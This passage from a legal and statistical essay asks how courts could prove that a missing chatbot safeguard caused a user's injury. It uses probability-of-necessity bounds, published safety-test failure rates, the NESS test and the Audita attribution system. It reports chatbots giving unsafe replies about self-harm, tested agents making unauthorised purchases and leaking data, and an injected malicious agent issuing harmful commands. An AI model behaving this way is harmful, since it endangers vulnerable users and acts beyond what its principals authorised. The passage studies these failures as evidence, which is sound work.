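If the first formula gives a negative number, the lower bound is 0, and if the second gives more than 1, the upper bound is 1. In the common version of the example, with rates of 60% and 40%, the bounds are 33% and 100%. In the rare version, with rates of 4% and 1%, they are 75% and 100%. The lower bounds come from the coupling in which the two models' outcomes move together, and the upper bounds from the coupling in which they are opposed.

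The bounds hold under four conditions. The fix must be the only systematic difference between the two tests, which engineers can arrange by giving both models the same conversations or by assigning conversations at random. The deployed model must cause the harm at least sometimes. The test conversations must resemble the claimant's, or the bounds may not apply to the claimant's case. Finally, there must be a fact about what the fixed model would have done on the evening in question, because otherwise there is no share b to bound.

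Under monotonicity, the deployed model does harm on every occasion when the fixed model does, so b equals p0 and the lower bound is exact.

A weaker assumption may be easier to defend. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (Chaoge, Han and colleagues, 2026) suggests assuming only that the two outcomes are positively related, so that occasions that go badly under one model tend to go badly under the other. The share b is then at least p1 × p0, and the probability of necessity is at most 1 − p0. In the common version, this narrows the range from 33–100% to 33–60%, which still includes 50%.

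Monotonicity can easily fail for a safeguard. A model trained to be more careful about symptoms might send more people to hospital but refuse to answer others, who then stay at home. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* gives an extreme numerical example. In a chatbot version, half of the users write in English and half in another language. The deployed model harms 40% of the English speakers and 10% of the others, while the fixed model harms 10% of the English speakers and 80% of the others. Overall, the fix raises the rate of harm from 25% to 45%.

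Among 1,000 users, the deployed model causes 250 injuries, 200 of them to English speakers. The fixed model would injure only 50 English speakers, so it would have prevented at least 150 of the 250 injuries, or 60%. For a claimant who writes in English, the lower bound is 75% (150 of 200). No court would say that a developer owed its users this fix, but the example shows that an average over all users can be a poor guide to an individual case.

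Records of users' own choices can also raise the lower bound. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) sets out the formula, which Tian and Pearl proved. Suppose that 1,000 users can choose between an old model and a new one, and half choose each. The old model injures 300 of its 500 users, and the new one injures 80 of its 500. In a separate experiment, everybody gets the new model, and it injures 220 in every 1,000. People who would have chosen the new model anyway account for 80 of these injuries, so people who would have chosen the old one must account for the other 140.

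The new model would therefore have prevented at least 160 of the old model's 300 injuries, or 53%. If the old model injured 420 in every 1,000 people when assigned at random, the experiment alone would support a minimum of only 48%. The extra records raise the minimum because the people who chose the old model were unusually vulnerable to it. Pearl had this kind of case in mind, and it could arise with any chatbot service that lets customers keep an older model.

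If a court skipped the bounds and asked only how the fixed model would probably have replied, a claimant could "prove" causation against a developer whose safeguard did nothing. In the rare version, the fixed model gives a good reply 99% of the time, but the deployed model does so 96% of the time. An identical copy of the deployed model, answering the same question with new random draws, would probably have given a good reply too. The lower bound avoids this problem because it is zero when the two rates are equal.

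### The rule that the risk must have doubled

The lower bound passes 50% when p1 is more than twice p0. Epidemiologists call the ratio p1/p0 the relative risk, and some American courts have adopted a relative risk of 2 as a threshold for evidence.

The best-known statement of the rule comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a suit over birth defects in children whose mothers had taken Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The US Supreme Court used the case to set the standard for scientific evidence, then sent it back to a federal appeals court. In 1995, the appeals court reasoned that these birth defects occur in about one in a thousand births without the drug. To show that Bendectin was more likely than not the cause, the families would need evidence that the rate among mothers who took it was more than two in a thousand. They had no such evidence and lost the case. The court left room for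 a claimant to combine a smaller relative risk with other evidence.

In 2004 a federal trial court in California applied the rule in the Silicone Gel litigation, in which women attributed their illnesses to breast implants. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* reports that the court required a doubling of the risk as proof of specific causation, meaning that the product caused this claimant's illness, not just that it can cause such illnesses.

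Under this rule, the claimant in the chatbot case wins in the rare version, where the relative risk is 4, and loses in the common version, where it is 1.5. The win is sound because a relative risk above 2 guarantees a probability of necessity above 50%, with or without monotonicity, as long as the comparison between the models was fair. But a relative risk of 1.5 shows only that the probability is at least 33%, so the rates alone do not justify the loss. The developer also needs monotonicity, or something close to it, to show that the probability is no higher.

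The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have criticised the rule on these grounds since the late 1980s. They point out that a relative risk compares total cases, so it can miss injuries. Suppose a chemical gives 100 workers a disease at the age of 50 that they would otherwise have developed at 70. A study that counts cases up to the age of 80 finds the same number with and without the chemical, and so a relative risk of 1. But each worker lost twenty years of health because of the chemical. In Greenland and Robins's view, courts have confused the share of cases that are additional with the share that the exposure caused. The first is only a minimum for the second, and finding the true share requires knowledge of how the exposure works, which the rates do not provide.

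Gentry's *Damned Causation* attacks the doubling rule by applying it to everyday jury cases. Gentry cites research suggesting that a 1% increase in speed raises the chance of a crash by about 2%, so driving at 90 miles an hour in a 70 zone increases the risk by well under 100%. Under a strict doubling rule, no jury could find that speeding had caused a crash unless the driver was doing at least 105. Few people would accept that, since jurors in a speeding case can consider the skid marks, the distance and the driver's reaction. Gentry objects to judges using a fixed threshold to keep a case from the jury, not to statistical evidence as such.

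### One reply or two thousand

Relative risk also depends on what the expert counts. Suppose that each reply in a long conversation has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous with the deployed model and 0.1% with the fixed model. Assume that replies are independent and that a single dangerous reply is enough to cause the injury. If r is the risk per reply, the chance of at least one dangerous reply in a conversation of n replies is 1 − (1 − r)^n. The bounds then depend heavily on n:

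| Replies in the conversation | Deployed model causes harm | Fixed model causes harm | Relative risk | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 5.0 | 80% | 100% |
| 400 | 87% | 33% | 2.6 | 62% | 77% |
| 2,000 | over 99.9% | 86% | 1.2 | 14% | 14% |

The safeguard is the same in every row and removes four in five dangerous replies. But the deployed model's chance of causing harm cannot rise above 100%, so the fixed model's chance gets closer to it as the conversation gets longer. The lower bound falls below 50% at 657 replies, so a claimant would satisfy the doubling rule with a conversation of 600 replies but not with one of 700.

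In the last row, the two bounds are nearly equal. The deployed model is practically certain to cause the harm at least once in 2,000 replies, so there are hardly any conversations in which only the fixed model would cause it. Disputes about couplings and monotonicity therefore become irrelevant, and the developer can show that the fix would have prevented only about 14% of these injuries.

The claimant's lawyer will therefore identify the reply that led to the injury, say the thirtieth, and ask whether the fixed model would have given it. If the fix never makes a safe reply dangerous, there is an 80% probability that it would not have, however long the conversation went on. The developer's lawyer will say that a user who sends thousands of messages would have received dangerous advice from the fixed model sooner or later. Both calculations are correct, but the first defines the harm as an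 injury from this reply and the second as an injury at any point in the conversation.

Greenland and Robins's criticism helps the claimant here. On average, the deployed model gives its first dangerous reply after 200 replies and the fixed model after 1,000. For someone who receives 50 replies a day, that is about the fourth day and the twentieth. In the roughly 16 days between, the person might get help or lose interest in the chatbot, and the calculation for 2,000 replies leaves out that possibility. Tort law generally treats bringing a harm forward as causing it. A driver who kills a terminally ill pedestrian has caused a death, although the pedestrian's short life expectancy may reduce the damages. The shorter unit therefore seems better when a claimant can point to a particular reply. When the injury builds up over months of conversation and no single reply stands out, there may be no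 shorter unit to use.

The independence assumption also matters and is probably false. Each reply becomes part of the input for the next, so a model that has agreed with a user's delusion once may well keep agreeing. If dangerous replies cluster in a few conversations, fewer conversations contain one than independence would predict. In the extreme case, where the replies in a conversation are either all safe or all dangerous, a conversation of 2,000 replies is no riskier than a single reply, and the lower bound returns to 80%. An expert should therefore measure whole conversations of the right length instead of extrapolating from single replies.

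### Failure rates that OpenAI has published

Developers often announce that an update has reduced bad replies by some percentage. That percentage is (p1 − p0)/p1, the lower bound on the probability of necessity, so readers can use it directly as evidence about causation.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. Clinicians compared its answers with those of GPT-4o, an older model, and automated graders compared it with the version of GPT-5 from August. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave results from a separate set of tests of the same update. For conversations about self-harm and suicide, the figures were these:

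| Measurement | Earlier model's failures | Updated model's failures | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o | – | – | 52% |
| Automated grading of over 1,000 hard conversations | 23% | 9% | 61% |
| Automated safety test, users expressing intent | 12.6% | 6.7% | 47% |
| Automated safety test, requests for instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% | 44% |
| Estimate for real traffic | – | – | 65% |

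Under the doubling rule, a claimant who says the developer should have released the October update earlier would win on three of these measurements and lose on two. The clinicians' 52% is particularly uncertain because it rests on 630 answers, so sampling error alone is at least about four percentage points either way, and because clinicians in OpenAI's reviews agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. The clinicians found smaller reductions on other subjects, of 39% for severe mental health symptoms such as psychosis and 42% for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

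Later measurements show that newer models do not always give unsafe answers less often. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) reports tests in which a program plays a user in a long conversation about self-harm. The May version of GPT-5.5 Instant gave unsafe answers in 14.8% of its messages, the June version in 3.3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released in August, in 9.9%. For someone injured while using the May version, the lower bound on the probability of but-for causation is 78% if the June version is the fixed model and 33% if the August model is. OpenAI did not see the same deterioration in its online experiments and said it would investigate the difference.

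These comparisons involve two versions of a model, which may differ in many ways besides the safeguard that a claimant says was missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. OpenAI tested models as agents that use email, browsers and other office software, with and without a written policy telling them when to stop and ask the user for approval. The policy reduced unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, from 18.8% to 8.0% in GPT-5.6 Sol and from 3.4% to 3.0% in GPT-6 Astra. The lower bounds on the probability of but-for causation are therefore 57% and 12%, respectively.

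So leaving out the same safeguard could count as a cause of harm with one model and not with the other, because Astra had already learned most of the cautious behavior the safeguard was meant to provide. Astra's rate of data leaks even rose slightly with the safeguard in place, from 4.3% to 4.5%. The difference may be due to chance, but a safeguard can also cause harm.

All these rates are limited evidence of what happened to one person. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the tests, and it warns that the error rates are not representative of ordinary use. The models can still be compared because both face the same prompts, and a claimant's conversation may well have been difficult too. But a test built around the earlier model's failures probably contains few of the new model's own, so it may overstate the improvement. The system card results also describe models without the service's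 other protections, such as separate programs that screen messages.

Many people who receive an unsafe answer come to no harm, and the proportion who are harmed may differ between models, because one model's unsafe answers may be more persuasive than another's. The tests with simulated users count unsafe messages rather than conversations that contain at least one, so a court would again have to decide which unit to use. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledges that most tests in this field have concentrated on emergencies, so less is known about other conversations on mental health.

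Outside researchers can measure how much a model's answers to a question vary by asking the question repeatedly. In a 2025 study, Ryan McBain and colleagues at the RAND Corporation asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous. But a question with no failures in 100 attempts could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%, which would mean many failures in a service with over a billion users. The study also compared rival products rather than a deployed model with a fixed version of it, so it can be used to estimate p1 but not p0.

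### Whether a rate can prove one person's case

Suppose the claimant has perfect figures, and the lower bound is 75%. Lawyers call such a number naked statistical evidence, and they have long objected to deciding a case on it alone. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, a Massachusetts case from 1945, a driver said a bus had forced her off course at night. She could not identify the bus, but the defendant was the company licensed to run buses on that street. The court held that favourable odds were not enough without evidence about the actual bus.

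The objection has some force against failure rates. In the rare version of the example, the deployed model injures 40 people in 1,000 conversations. All 40 can present the same figure of 75%, so all 40 will win. If monotonicity holds, though, 10 of them would have been injured anyway, and the developer pays for 40 injuries when it caused only 30. In the common version, all 600 claimants lose and the developer pays nothing, although the fix would have spared at least 200 of them. Awarding damages in proportion to the probability of causation would bring total compensation closer to the harm caused, but it would not identify which claimants the fix would have spared.

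One reply is that the bus case was about which bus was on the road, which a witness could have established by reading its number. Here, the model that wrote the dangerous reply is known, and the dispute is over what a different model would have written. As Gentry observes about negligence in general, nobody sees the world in which the defendant took care. Jurors who decide that a slower car would have stopped also rely on how cars usually behave. A rule against general evidence would defeat nearly every claim that depends on the but-for test, including many that courts readily accept.

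Another reply is that the evidence can be made much more specific. Gentry proposes that courts first personalise the statistics by using the rate for people with the claimant's characteristics and medical history instead of an average. In medicine, courts soon run out of similar patients. With a chatbot, an engineer can rerun the claimant's actual conversation thousands of times with every word and setting the same, which no clinical trial can do with a patient. If the test reproduces everything about the original conversation except the random draws, it is hard to dismiss the rate as a fact about other people.

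Comparing the two models' rates of harm works best for a single reply. In a long conversation, the comparison has the same weakness as a replay, because the user's later messages depend on the deployed model's earlier answers. Starting again from the first message requires a simulated user, and the rates then depend on how closely that user resembles the claimant.

Gentry's second step concerns what a jury does with the personalised rate. It divides the injured into an avoidable class, whom proper care would have spared, and an inevitable class, whom it would not. Gentry argues that the rate is necessary but not sufficient when a harm leaves evidence of which class a person belongs to. Some harms leave no such evidence, but Gentry does not want a judge to dismiss either kind of case because the rate falls below a threshold. This is persuasive for the first kind, because jurors have something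 else to weigh. It is less clear what they would weigh for the second kind, and two juries with identical evidence could reach opposite verdicts without being able to explain why.

Whether such evidence exists for a chatbot's dangerous reply depends largely on the service's records. If the service kept the random number generator's state, a replay may show that the fixed model would have given this user the same dangerous advice, even though that model gives it only once in a thousand runs. The 80% lower bound would then be accurate for such replies as a group but a poor guide to this one. If the state is lost, the rates may be the best evidence available.

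## Causes as necessary parts of a sufficient set: the NESS test

Replaying an incident and comparing failure rates both involve replacing the deployed model with the fixed one and changing nothing else. The comparison is misleading when something else would have caused the same injury anyway. Such an injury is overdetermined, meaning that two or more causes were each enough to produce it. For example, a user might read the same dangerous advice on a website and in a chatbot's reply, or two companies might each omit a safeguard when both safeguards were needed to prevent the injury.

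According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, the but-for test works for an injury with several causes as long as the injury would not have happened if any one of them had been absent. A user's illness and a chatbot's bad advice can both be but-for causes of one injury. The test fails when the injury is overdetermined, meaning that each cause makes the other unnecessary.

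### Two fires and one house

In *Anderson*, a Minnesota case from 1920, a railway carelessly started a fire that merged with another of unknown origin and burned the claimant's property. If either fire alone would have destroyed the property, neither was a but-for cause, because the other would have destroyed it anyway. It then seems that nothing burned the property. As Robertson recounts, the court held the railway liable for the full damage because its fire was a "material or substantial element" in causing it. Few people would dispute the result, but the phrase doesn't explain how to reach it. Fischer (1992), in *Causation in Fact in Omission Cases*, observes that courts give juries the words "substantial factor" in such cases without defining them, so jurors rely on common sense.

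The legal scholars H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré worked out a more exact test, which the law professor Richard Wright developed in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, call his work the most successful and influential of recent years in this area. The test is called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". To apply it, one looks for a set of conditions that actually existed and together guaranteed the harm. A condition is a cause if the set would no longer guarantee the harm without it.

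For the railway's fire, the set might contain that fire, the dry weather, the oxygen in the air and the position of the house. Together these were enough to burn the house, even without the other fire. Without the railway's fire, the rest of the set would not have burned the house. The railway's fire was therefore a cause, and the other fire was a cause by the same reasoning.

Wright also extends the test to a contribution too small to do the harm alone. Suppose one fire was big enough to burn the house and the other was not. Wright describes the big fire only as "at least large enough" to burn the house once the small one joined it. This is true, and a set that describes the big fire only this way is sufficient only if it also includes the small one. So the small fire was a cause too. According to Fischer, Hart and Honoré would not have gone this far.

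The Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* explains that lawyers have for generations cited *Anderson* as authority for holding a defendant liable when their act was one of several sufficient causes. The American Law Institute adopted *Anderson*'s approach in section 27 of the Restatement (Third), under which, if each of several acts would have been a but-for cause in the absence of the others, each counts as a factual cause. An official comment extends this to any act that was necessary to at least one "causal set".

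Robertson thinks the comment is too broad. He imagines eight people who independently lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain. Seven each supply 33% of the force needed to push it over, and the eighth, Harriet, supplies 1%. Harriet plus any three of the others make exactly 100%, so she is a necessary member of a sufficient set and therefore a factual cause. The Restatement relieves her of liability only through a separate section on trivial contributions. Robertson found no court decision that used causal sets. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law*, warns that they allow a finding of causation against someone whose conduct was neither necessary nor sufficient. Garmisa reports that the highest court of Massachusetts prefers the but-for test even in most cases with several alleged causes.

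### The same bad advice from a chatbot and a website

Suppose the user with the dangerous symptom asked the chatbot and also read a health website, and both said the symptom could wait. Either source alone would have kept the user at home. Without the chatbot's reply, the user would still have stayed at home because of the website, so the reply was not a but-for cause. Under the NESS test, both sources were causes, just as both fires were.

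A claim that compares the model with a fixed version, however, replaces the chatbot's reply instead of removing it. The new reply may counteract the website's advice by telling the user to go to hospital at once. If the user would have believed the chatbot over the website, the but-for test works normally. The injury is overdetermined only if the user would have stayed at home despite the conflicting advice.

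The website can still affect the outcome of the case. In the rare version of the example, the probability of necessity is 75% if the two models' outcomes move together. Suppose that half of all users who receive conflicting advice follow the website, regardless of the random draws. The fix would then have prevented only 37.5% of the injuries, which puts the probability of necessity below the 50% the claimant needs. Under the NESS test, a court can use a set that leaves the website out, which brings the figure back to 75%. The test cannot remove the other 25%, because on those evenings the sampler would have produced the same bad reply from the fixed model.

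Perhaps the fixed model would have declined to answer, and the user would then have searched the web and found the same bad advice on a website that, in fact, they never opened. The deployed model's reply again fails the but-for test. But the website's advice was not one of the actual conditions, because nobody read it. Of the two, only the chatbot's reply belongs to a sufficient set, so only the chatbot caused the injury.

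Factual causation does not settle what the developer must pay. Sebok (2024), in *Damages*, explains that section 27 deliberately leaves this question to another part of the Restatement. If both the developer and the website's publisher were negligent, both can be liable. If the publisher made an innocent mistake, the draft section on damages takes no position, because two principles conflict: wrongdoers should repair the consequences of what they did, but nobody should have to pay for a loss that would have happened naturally. A claimant could therefore prove causation and still face an argument that the damages are zero.

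### Two missing safeguards

Suppose the chatbot runs inside a health app. The developer should have supplied a detector that flags emergencies, and the company that operates the app should have added a screen that connects flagged users to a nurse. Neither did. The screen would have opened only if the detector had flagged a user, and the detector's warnings would have reached no one without the screen. Under the but-for test, each company can therefore correctly say that its own omission made no difference.

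If one company had a duty to provide both safeguards, the problem disappears, because correcting its conduct means adding both. The experts must then test the safeguards together. An engineer who switched them on one at a time might find that injuries stayed at 4% and wrongly conclude that neither mattered, even though the two together would have cut the rate to 1%.

Lawyers have argued over the same structure since *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928), an Alabama case about a rented car. In the textbook version, the rental company failed to repair the brakes, the driver never pressed the pedal, and the car hit the claimant. The car would have stopped only if the company had repaired the brakes and the driver had pressed the pedal. In the actual case, the evidence about the brakes conflicted, and some of it suggested that the driver had sped over a crowded crossing without trying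 to brake. Justice Sayre sent the case back because the trial judge had refused two of the company's proposed jury instructions. He did not discuss what should happen if the company and the driver had both been at fault.

Wright applies the NESS test to the textbook version and concludes that the driver caused the accident and the company did not, because bad brakes have an effect only when somebody tries to use them, and nobody tried. Fischer reverses the argument. Failing to press the pedal has an effect only when the brakes work, and these did not, so the company caused the accident and the driver did not. Both arguments fit the form of the test. Hart and Honoré give a third answer, that both omissions are causes, in an example where two people each fail to turn off their own switch and both switches must be off to prevent a fire. Yet they also say that an employer who fails to provide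 safety equipment does not cause an injury to a worker who would never have used it, and Fischer finds these two conclusions hard to reconcile. In Fischer's view, courts have to decide such cases on grounds of policy, because the but-for test gives no solution and the NESS test allows too many.

The two switches are the better comparison for the health app. A dangerous symptom, a bad reply and a missing detector were enough for the injury whether or not the screen existed, and the missing detector was a necessary part of that set. The same is true of the missing screen if it replaces the missing detector in the set. Fischer considers whether people blame the driver because the driver failed last, but in an app the detector and the screen would run within the same second. If neither omission counted as a cause, the user would recover nothing because two companies were careless instead of one.

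The torts scholar William Prosser suggested a way to reach this result without changing the test of causation. If the developer had supplied the detector, the operator's missing screen would have been a but-for cause, and the user could have sued the operator. The developer's carelessness therefore destroyed a valuable claim, and the developer should pay for it. By the same reasoning, the operator should pay for destroying the user's claim against the developer. Robertson reports that few scholars and even fewer courts have supported this idea.

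### Causal models and degrees of responsibility

*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) traces part of the trouble to the word "sufficient", which the NESS test leaves undefined. The paper defines it with a causal model, a set of equations of the kind Pearl uses for counterfactuals. A set of conditions is sufficient if, once we fix them, the equations produce the harm. For the health app, the equation could be:

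injury = bad reply AND (no detector OR no screen)

Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern used such models to define an actual cause, or a cause of one particular event. In the modified version of their definition, a group of events caused a harm if changing those events, while some other facts stayed as they actually were, would have removed the harm, and if no smaller group meets that condition. In the health app, adding the detector alone would not have prevented the injury, but adding both safeguards would have, so the two omissions together are a cause and each is part of it.

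If the fixed model had declined to answer, the user would have opened the website and stayed at home anyway. But the definition lets us hold other facts as they were, so we can keep the website unopened while we change the reply. The injury then does not occur, so the reply was a cause.

The answer always depends on the equations. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, regards this as an advantage, because people who agree on the definition can argue about which model better describes the world. Wright and Fischer could state their disagreement about the brakes as a disagreement about equations, but they could not use Halpern's method to decide which equations to write.

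Halpern also describes a degree of responsibility, which he developed with Hana Chockler. It is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, every vote for the winner is decisive and has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each vote has a degree of 1/6. In the health app, one other change is needed, so each missing safeguard has a degree of 1/2. These degrees need not add up to 1 and are not shares of the damages.

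Degree of blame accounts for uncertainty by averaging degree of responsibility over the situations a person thought possible, weighted by their probability. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The man with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A court that doesn't know the random number generator's state can average in the same way. In the rare version, the missing safeguard has a degree of responsibility of 1 for three quarters of the bad replies and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.75, which again equals the probability of necessity.

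### When nothing guarantees the reply

The NESS test requires a set of conditions that guaranteed the harm. Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, base it on the philosopher John Stuart Mill's "covering law" account, in which general laws connect a complete set of conditions to its result. But in the rare version, the user's question, the deployed model and its settings produce the bad reply only 4% of the time. If there are no other conditions to include, no set was sufficient, so under the test neither the model nor anything else caused the reply.

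One repair is to count the model's actual random draws as a condition. Halpern does the equivalent in his models. Lightning does not always start a fire, so he adds a background variable for everything else that matters, which keeps the equation deterministic. Fischer's example of a steam locomotive shows why this suits an imperfect safeguard. The railway should have fitted a device that stops perhaps 70% of sparks, and whether it would have stopped the one that started the fire depends on that spark. Similarly, whether a safeguard would have stopped a chatbot's harmful output depends on the random draws.

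In the replay example, the bad reply occurred only if the noise for "wait" led the noise for "go" by at least 3.18 with the deployed model, or 4.60 with the fixed one. At a lead of 3.9, the question, the lead and the missing safeguard were together sufficient for the bad reply, and would not have been sufficient if any one of them were removed, so the missing safeguard was a cause. At a lead of 5.2, the question and the lead were sufficient with either model, so the missing safeguard was not a cause. The NESS test gives the same result as a replay in both cases.

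Wright's treatment of the small fire threatens this result. A lead of 5.2 is also "at least 3.18", and if the set contains only that weaker description, it needs the safeguard's absence to be sufficient after all. The omission would then count as a cause of every bad reply the deployed model gave, even when the fixed model would have given the same one. The best answer to this problem is in Wright's own work. *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability* explains that an omission usually contributes to a harm through the failure of a process that would have prevented it. At a lead of 5.2 the safeguard would have prevented nothing. But knowing this requires asking what the safeguard would have done, which is the but-for question. Counting the draws therefore saves the NESS test, but the test loses the independence from counterfactuals that was part of its appeal.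 It also makes the answer depend on the service's sampler and on whether anyone kept its records.

A court could instead treat a set as sufficient if it made the harm highly probable. This would excuse the developer in both versions of the example, since neither 4% nor 60% is a high probability, and rare failures would never have a cause. The threshold would also be arbitrary. In the earlier example of a conversation with 2,000 replies, the deployed model causes harm over 99.9% of the time and the fixed model 86%. The missing safeguard would be a cause if the threshold were 95%, because only the set that includes it would be sufficient, but not if the threshold were 85%, because both sets would be.

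The philosopher Luke Fenton-Glynn proposed a probabilistic extension of the Halpern-Pearl definition. Roughly, an event is an actual cause if it made the harm more probable than the alternative would have, when we hold suitable other facts fixed and take account of what actually happened between the event and the harm. The definition doesn't require that the cause guarantee the harm, or that anyone have a record of the model's random draws. But because the missing safeguard raises the probability of the bad reply from 1% to 4%, its absence would be a cause of all 40 injuries in every thousand conversations, including the 10 that would have happened anyway if the models' outcomes move together. The absence of a safeguard that lowered the rate only from 4% to 3.9% would also be a cause of all 40, although that safeguard might have prevented just one of them. The preponderance standard would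 then exclude few claims, because jurors could be certain of a small increase in risk.

Counting the draws is the closest of the three to the question courts ask in tort cases, and it fits how a language model works, because the reply follows from the input and the draws.

### Audita: dividing responsibility among several agents

Overdetermination becomes more likely when several AI agents work together, because one may repeat another's mistake and a third may fail to catch it. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents a system for investigating such incidents. Every agent signs its messages and cites the messages it acted on, and the system seals them in a record that nobody can secretly alter. After an accident, the system discards any command whose effects never reached the outcome. It grades the remaining messages and omissions with the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, then reruns the incident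 to check each proposed cause. The final report lists duty, breach, causation and harm separately, so it can show that an agent broke a rule but that the breach made no difference to the outcome.

Du and Chen prove that their test finds the same causes as the NESS test when the model of the incident is monotone, meaning that adding a harmful message or omission never prevents the harm. This extends the earlier monotonicity assumption from one fix to every event in the incident. The proof starts from the minimal sets of actual events sufficient for the harm. The health app incident has two: the bad reply with the missing detector, and the bad reply with the missing screen. Preventing the injury requires breaking every such set. Correcting the reply breaks both, so the reply is a cause with a degree of 1. Supplying both safeguards also breaks both, so each omission is a cause with a degree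 of 1/2.

In general, each member of a smallest group that breaks all the sufficient sets must be the only member that breaks some particular set, since otherwise the group would not need it. That member is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set. Conversely, none of these sets contains another, so for any event in one set, we can break all the other sets with events from outside that set. The event is then needed to break its own set. The proof applies only after Audita has discarded commands that had no effect, so it does not show whether unrepaired brakes that nobody pressed had an effect.

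Audita was tested on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems. Each team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator to combine their answers, and a verifier. Faults were injected, and each method's error was measured as the total difference between the degrees of responsibility it assigned and the correct ones. The error was 0.589 for a language model asked to name the component at fault, 0.408 for a method that removes one step at a time, and 0.159 for Audita, which did not see the correct answers to the problems. In 138 of 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible, so naming only one would have missed the other.

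Du and Chen also built CulpaBench, a set of over 1,000 simulated incidents based on 42 public records of robot accidents. When two commands were each enough to cause the harm, Audita gave each the correct degree of 1/2. Removing one step at a time gave both commands 0, because this method applies the but-for test to each command separately. On 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita assigned no blame, while the language models always identified a culprit, even though "none" was an allowed answer.

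Audita's error on the main CulpaBench structures was zero. The correct answers came from the same definition of responsibility that Audita uses, so the score confirms only that the program computes the definition correctly. Courts would still have to decide whether to adopt that definition. On 184 existing logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version identified the right agent 41% of the time, no better than the language models' 41–51%. The paper also excludes harms that build up without a definite moment of occurrence, such as an injury from months of conversation.

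In another test, a malicious agent issued a harmful command only if it had received an innocent agent's ordinary message. The innocent message was therefore a true but-for cause in all 600 incidents, and Audita reported it as one. Audita never found the innocent agent culpable, because that agent had broken no duty. Findings of culpability depend heavily on which duties the operators have registered. Changing only the standard of conduct changed the finding in 69.8% of cases.

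How much Audita's causal finding proves depends on how it reruns the incident. The exact mode needs open models, fixed seeds and one replay at a time on an idle server, because of the rounding problem described earlier. It shows what would have happened under the change, with the draws as part of the conditions. For commercial services that nobody can rerun exactly, Audita uses a statistical mode. It repeats the incident many times with and without the suspected cause and confirms the cause only if the rate of harm falls by at least:

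d + 2√(ln(4/α) / 2n)

Here d is the smallest reduction that the investigators care about, α is the accepted chance of a false finding, and n is the number of runs of each kind. With α at 5% and n at 1,000, the second term is 9.4 percentage points. If d is 5 points, the safeguard in the common version, which lowers the rate by 20 points, would usually pass. The safeguard in the rare version would almost never pass, however many runs the investigators did, because it lowers the rate by only 3 points, which is less than d.

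This order is backwards for a but-for claim, because the rare safeguard has the higher lower bound on the probability of necessity (75% against 33%). A claimant who relies on Audita's statistical mode would still have to calculate those bounds.

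## Paying for the lost chance instead of the whole harm

In the common version of the example, the missing safeguard caused 200 of the 600 injuries in every 1,000 conversations, if monotonicity holds. But each injured user can show only a 33% probability that the missing safeguard caused their injury, so they all lose and the developer pays nothing.

Patients who sue careless doctors have long had the same difficulty. If a doctor misses a cancer that would probably have been fatal anyway, the family cannot show that good care would probably have saved the patient. Nearly half the American states therefore recognise loss of chance, a doctrine that lets claimants recover damages for a reduced chance of a better outcome when they cannot prove but-for causation of the outcome itself.

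### Missed diagnoses in America and England

In *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (Washington State, 1983), one of the best-known American cases, a negligent delay in diagnosis raised a patient's risk of dying from 61% to 75%, and he died (Pressman, *Probabilistic Tort Law*, 2026). A timely diagnosis would probably not have saved him, so under the ordinary rule his family would have received nothing. The court let them recover part of the damages because it thought the rule amounted to a "blanket release from liability" whenever a patient's chance of survival was below 50%.

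In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a Massachusetts jury found that a doctor's negligence had raised a patient's risk of dying of stomach cancer from 62.5% to between 95% and 100%. The jury awarded a proportionate share of the full damages for his death, and the state's highest court upheld the award. In round numbers, if negligence raises the risk from 60% to 100% and full damages are $1 million, the family receives $400,000. The court overruled part of *Matsuyama* in 2021, but on other grounds, and Pressman still counts Massachusetts among the states that have the doctrine.

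Pressman points out that the ordinary rule fails claimants whenever negligence less than doubles their risk. This can happen even when the initial risk was below 50%, although some courts assume that the loss-of-chance doctrine is only for patients who started above that level. In *Renzi v. Paredes* (2008), negligence raised a patient's risk from 42% to 70%. The illness accounts for 42 of those 70 points and the negligence for 28, so the illness remains the more likely cause. Similarly, in the common version of the example, 40 of the 60 points remain after the fix.

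A 2015 survey found that 24 states had some version of the doctrine, 17 had rejected it and nine had not decided. Since then, North Carolina's highest court has left the question to the legislature, and Maryland's has reaffirmed its refusal to adopt the doctrine. Hawaii's highest court decided that its substantial-factor test already covers these cases.

Courts have justified the doctrine in two ways. Some openly relax the standard of proof and award damages in proportion to the probability that the defendant caused the harm. Most now redefine the injury as the loss of a chance of survival, so the claimant can prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the defendant caused it. Section 8 of a 2024 draft of the Restatement (Third)'s part on medical malpractice also redefines the injury. The draft takes no position on whether a patient may sue before anyone knows how the illness will end.

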